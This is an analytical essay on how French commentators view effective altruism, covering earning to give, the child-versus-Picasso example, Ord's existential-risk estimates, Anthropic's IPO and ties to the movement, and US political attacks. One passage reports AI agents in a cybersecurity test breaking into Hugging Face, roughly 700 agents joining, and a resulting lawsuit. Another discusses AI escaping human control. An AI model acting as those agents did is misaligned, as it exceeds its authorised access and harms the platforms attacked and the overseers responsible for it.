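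Unease about earning to give appeared in French before FTX collapsed. In October 2016 the Swiss daily *Le Temps* (2016) explained that, by this reasoning, a trader is more effective than a charity worker because the trader can give more, and then asked, "Cynique ?" The collapse gave that suspicion a famous example, but there is little sign that it became the main objection in French. Hermann still published MacAskill's book in French three years after the collapse, and the summary of Broi's 2026 article places the controversies mainly in the United States and connects them with the governance of technology.

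### The child and the Picasso

In August 2026 the conservative French magazine *Causeur* published another piece of foreign criticism, *L'opium des puissants* ("the opium of the powerful"), an attack by the British journalist Andrew Orlowski. According to its standfirst, effective altruism taken to the point of delirium means sacrificing a child to save a Picasso and giving the profits to charity. The standfirst calls this a "néo-morale Excel" (a new spreadsheet morality) that helps tech gurus gain a hold over many people, including heads of state.

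The example seems to go back to a public debate in which Giles Fraser, an English priest, asked MacAskill whether to save a child or a Picasso from a burning building. As Fraser told the story, MacAskill chose the painting because selling it would pay for enough mosquito nets to save many more children. The point was that a child who would otherwise die of malaria matters as much as the child in the fire, even though nobody can identify that child.

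In his newsletter post *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Singer says donors have directed 1.4 billion dollars to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is about 4,100 dollars a life, so the proceeds from a painting sold for 10 million dollars would save roughly 2,400 people.

The word "sacrifier" changes the example. MacAskill's rescuer didn't start the fire and can save only the child or the painting, whereas someone who sacrifices a child for money causes the death. A person might accept saving the painting and still forbid the sacrifice. Many people will reject saving the painting too, and with reason, since it probably belongs to someone else and a rescuer may owe something special to the child in front of them. Effective altruists who believe in such duties can save the child and still support cost-effective charity.

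Chappell, who takes a utilitarian view on this point, would be less accommodating. A contributor who supports animal sanctuaries asks whether people can ignore the animals they could rescue in order to save more by indirect means. Chappell replies that people who refuse the indirect means ignore even more animals. The same reply applies to the children, and it is hard to reject without claiming that nearness or a special duty matters. Few people would call it delirium when a collector spends 10 million dollars on a Picasso, though that choice also leaves some 2,400 people unsaved.

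None of this supports the claim about heads of state, which needs evidence about particular leaders and decisions. At least one government has publicly rejected effective altruism. According to Singer's post, the US Department of War declared in the autumn of 2026 that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism".

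## How does French debate treat the movement's concern with AI risk?

Effective altruists came to AI risk by the same reasoning that leads them to fund mosquito nets. They look for large problems that extra money or work could reduce and that few other people are working on. Advanced AI seemed to fit when the movement took an interest, because a system that escaped human control might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and hardly anyone was studying how to prevent that. In an invented example, 10 million dollars of research cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. That would save on average 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, at 1,250 dollars each, while the health charities in Singer's newsletter post need about 4,100 dollars to save a life. Long-termisme also counts everyone who might live later, which makes the research's cost per life far lower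 still.

Nobody can measure the "one in a million" figure. In *Futuribles* (2026), the Geneva philosopher Antonin Broi presents a well-known attempt to estimate the danger itself, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He gave AI that doesn't share human preferences a one in ten chance of causing one, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. Broi stresses that these are Ord's personal degrees of confidence, open to revision. Even if Ord overestimated the AI risk a hundredfold, it would still be about level with his estimate for nuclear war. But donors also need to know how much their money would lower a risk, which Ord's numbers don't measure.

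The claim that few others work on the problem is also less true than it was. Broi describes a crowded field of organisations that forecast AI progress, test new models and study how to govern them. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, shifted its strategy towards AI in April 2025. By the movement's own reasoning, each newcomer makes additional funding a little less useful, unless the danger grows just as fast. Many in the field think it has. According to Broi, the rapid progress of generative AI since the early 2020s persuaded them that the time to act might soon run out.

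### The interview in Le Grand Continent

On 27 November 2026, eight days after the AI company Anthropic went public, the French online journal Le Grand Continent published *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, an interview with Broi by Xavier Olessa-Daragon and Elise Mekkaoui. In the standfirst, the journal assumes that effective altruism serves the AI giants and asks how a method for evaluating anti-poverty policy ended up doing so ("fini par servir").

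The claims in the introduction are the interviewers' own, not Broi's. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui write that effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried hide his fraud behind a veil of virtue, but that the movement's supposed influence on AI calls for a closer look at its origins. They cite a *TechCrunch* estimate that Anthropic could send up to 156 billion dollars to philanthropy, and they see the movement's influence behind this. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has close ties to the movement, they say. Anthropic also has a Public Benefit Fund that is due to receive 5% of its shares, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose name reminds them of long-termisme. They add that *The Economist* devoted a special issue to effective altruism in October 2026 and called it the most important idea of this century. The issue probably included some criticism too, since it gave William MacAskill a right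 of reply.

The evidence that Anthropic and effective altruism share a history is much stronger than the evidence that the company is allied with the movement today. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Thomas Urbain of AFP reported that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and a leading advocate of effective altruism. *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. But Scribner adds that neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. Many people consider Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now keeps his distance from it.

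The Trust's powers are more informative than its name, which proves very little because many companies talk about long-term benefit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reports that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. That limits what shareholders can demand, but founders could want such a limit without caring about people thousands of years from now.

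The money could matter more. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly 1.75 trillion dollars. At that price, 5% of the shares would be worth almost 88 billion. Broi estimates that the whole movement now mobilises about a billion dollars a year, so 156 billion would be enough for a century and a half at that rate. But the 156 billion is an "up to" figure for philanthropy in general, and the actual total could be much lower. Donors with Anthropic shares may also prefer universities, hospitals or museums.

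Broi knows the movement well. He is a postdoctoral researcher who works on the role of effectiveness in philanthropic decisions, according to the University of Geneva's *Antonin Broi*. He has translated an introduction to long-termisme, and EA Geneva's *Philanthropy Ethics & Effective Altruism* announced a talk by him. His article in *Futuribles* appeared before Anthropic's listing, so it can't show what will happen to the money, but it gives a different account of how the movement came to be concerned with AI.

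Broi traces effective altruism to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that distance makes no moral difference to our duty to help, and to the growing use of randomised trials and cost-effectiveness studies in development economics. Effective altruists went further than the economists by comparing causes with each other as well as charities within a cause, a principle Broi calls "neutralité de cause".

This makes the standfirst's question look slightly wrong. The trials that showed which anti-poverty programmes worked are no use for studying extinction, and nobody adopted them for that purpose. Singer's impartiality and the habit of comparing causes did carry over to AI, and both could have led the movement away from poverty from the start. Broi notes that the change has brought the movement two opposite complaints. Some critics say it prefers whatever is easy to count and so neglects political reform,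 while others say it bets on scenarios that nobody can check. Both complaints can be fair, because the first is about anti-poverty work such as mosquito nets and the second is about AI.

### An American quarrel

The interview followed an autumn of American attacks on the movement. In September 2026 several AI leaders called for slower development because they feared a catastrophe, and the Trump administration attacked them. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that have ties to the movement and want tougher rules, which he argued could handicap the United States against its competitors. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective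 Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration thought the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

AFP is a French agency, but Urbain wrote his 9 November report from San Francisco, and all the accusers he names are American. The *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult", the conservative *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". French-language news searches find only English copies of the report, including one from the South African broadcaster eNCA, though AFP may well have issued it in French too.

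These critics give little evidence for calling the movement a "cult". It has no leader or spokesperson, and one participant at its New York conference told Urbain that its values are open to different interpretations. That weakens the charge but doesn't fully refute it, because a group can pressure its members without a leader. Reus's remark about a "house of words" was a more careful French observation of something similar.

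Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered the charge of alarmism by saying that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that it would be false to equate it with effective altruism. He said that for many years global health and development have received "much more money than AI". Broi's figures are consistent with this. GiveWell alone gave almost 350 million dollars to health charities in poor countries in 2025, about a third of Broi's estimate for the whole movement.

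But Robinson's totals cover only donations, and the movement also directs careers and attention, so they miss the change of strategy at 80,000 Hours. In France, AI is also one of the main causes that active members give to. A critic who meets mainly these members could reasonably conclude that AI matters more to them than one would infer from these totals.

French outlets have adopted much of the debate over AI risk along with its American figures. Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026) is the French version of an article titled "Doomers vs boosters" in English, and introduces the debate through Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The French headline favours the boosters more than the English one does, because "alarmiste" suggests someone who frightens people without good reason, while "partisan" simply means a supporter and loses the hint of salesmanship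 in "booster". Neither the headline nor the summary mentions effective altruism, so the article is better evidence of French vocabulary for AI risk than of French opinion of the movement.

Broi also starts in America, with defence secretary Pete Hegseth's attack on Anthropic, but asks how the name of a philanthropic movement became a term of abuse in a dispute about weapons. These few articles can't show what most French commentators think, because French writing on AI also includes books, parliamentary reports and the work of campaign groups.

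### Distant risks and present harms

One complaint is that distant risks distract from present harms, and it is true that money and working hours spent on preventing extinction aren't available for anything else. In *Futuribles*, Broi reports a version of this complaint, in which critics accuse the movement of overvaluing promises of "impact hypothétique et lointain" (hypothetical and distant impact). He also gives the reply that most of what long-termists recommend would also benefit people alive today, so their view does not amount to sacrificing the present for the future.

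This reply works well for pandemics and nuclear war, and it works for AI if the danger is a matter of decades. Ord's one in ten, spread evenly over a century, is about one in a thousand a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would average about 8 million deaths a year among people now alive. People can find that alarming without caring about unborn generations, but only if they accept Ord's estimate, or at least a good fraction of it.

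By late 2026, sceptics could no longer answer that AI was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's Claude had helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In July, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

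METR is one of the AI safety organisations that Broi describes, so a suspicious reader may want other evidence. California took the break-in seriously enough to sue OpenAI over it, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). None of this shows that AI is likely to kill everyone. Breaking into a website is far from taking over the world, and skill at mathematics doesn't give a system hostile aims. But loss of control over AI agents is now also a present harm that has led to legal action, so the line between the two kinds of risk has become harder to draw.

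The two concerns can also share remedies. Outside inspectors with access to a new model can check whether it makes biased decisions or helps with fraud, as well as whether it has dangerous abilities. The concerns compete more directly for donations, because each euro can go to only one charity. A donor who thinks Ord's figures are guesswork has good reason to fund mosquito nets instead.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

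Warnings about AI could help the companies that build it, because they make the product sound extraordinarily powerful and can lead to rules that only large companies can afford. When Dario Amodei proposed legislation for leading AI companies in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

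Le Grand Continent suggests that the movement serves AI companies, while Sacks complains that groups with ties to it hold back American AI. Both could be partly right, because a rule can slow the whole industry and still favour its biggest firms. Not all investors welcome such rules, however. Broi describes effective accelerationism, a current that its supporters built in open opposition to effective altruism. Its members distrust any brake on AI, and the billionaire Marc Andreessen is one of its best-known figures.

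Some of the warnings would have cost AI companies money if anyone had acted on them. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Broi lists the letter among the products of the AI safety world, in which the movement has influence. A few signatories may have had mixed motives, since a pause would have given smaller rivals time to catch up, but it would be an odd request from allies of the leading companies.

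Broi begins with Hegseth's attack on Anthropic, which is better evidence about the company. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and denounced what Broi translates as its moralising rhetoric of "altruisme efficace". If the decision stood, no military contractor or partner could do business with Anthropic. A company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have given way. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop developing a profitable model because of a risk of extinction.

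OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 points to a different weakness. The directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed their decision a few days later under heavy pressure. Some of them had links with networks close to effective altruism. Broi reports that many people interpreted the dismissal as an attempt to strengthen safeguards, though the directors may have had other reasons. Whatever their motives, they acted against Altman and failed to keep him out of the company.

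The charge is more persuasive when it comes from people who want stronger limits on AI. Williams argues in an American essay, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), that effective altruists have such close ties with AI companies that they can't restrain them, and that they are too willing to let AI inherit the future. Broi presents the same difficulty as a dilemma. Someone who joins a leading company to make its models safer can test them and influence its policies, but may also help it win a race that makes everyone less safe. The movement's money raises the same problem. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017.

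Effective altruists have therefore sometimes helped AI companies, probably more than they meant to. The evidence that they warn about AI risk in order to help these companies is much weaker. The companies' motives also don't show whether the danger is real, since businesses can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke detector sellers do from fear of fire.

### Donors and policy

Broi titles his account of the movement's size "Un mouvement de taille réduite, mais à l'influence disproportionnée" (a small movement with disproportionate influence). More than 10,000 people have pledged through Giving What We Can to give at least a tenth of their income, and he estimates that several tens of thousands are involved in some way. In a survey he cites, only 1% to 2% of American adults could explain effective altruism even roughly. Yet in some fields the movement can direct funding, set priorities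 and influence what researchers study.

A few donors provide much of the movement's money, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Broi says that people often discuss this as a weakness, because the movement depends on these donors and may quietly come to share their values. An organisation may avoid a subject for fear of losing its next grant, even if no donor has told it to. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told Urbain that it is good for the movement to have no leader, but this does little to limit donors' influence if most of the money comes from the same few people.

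Anthropic's listing could make the movement less dependent on Good Ventures by creating more rich donors. But donors who still hold Anthropic shares would lose money if a law halted the company's most advanced work, so they might be slow to fund groups that campaign for such a law. They could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares before they give, or by letting people with no stake in the company choose the recipients.

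Torres (2026), an English-language critic, treats the matter as much simpler. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and concludes that its listing will send the movement billions of dollars, and that this should worry everyone. That conclusion depends on how many shareholders actually give to the movement's causes, which the founders' ties can't establish. Orlowski's claim about heads of state goes even further.

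Anyone making this charge should be able to name a decision that the money changed. Paying for research or a campaign is a normal way to influence policy, and AI companies and their investors do it too. The objection is stronger when officials don't know who paid for the advice they receive, or when every adviser depends on the same donor.

Broi gives no example from French or European law. The clearest French case of a donor's possible influence is the choice of articles that EA France had translated with Open Philanthropy's money. This is much less than influencing a law, but it may affect which dangers French newcomers hear about first.
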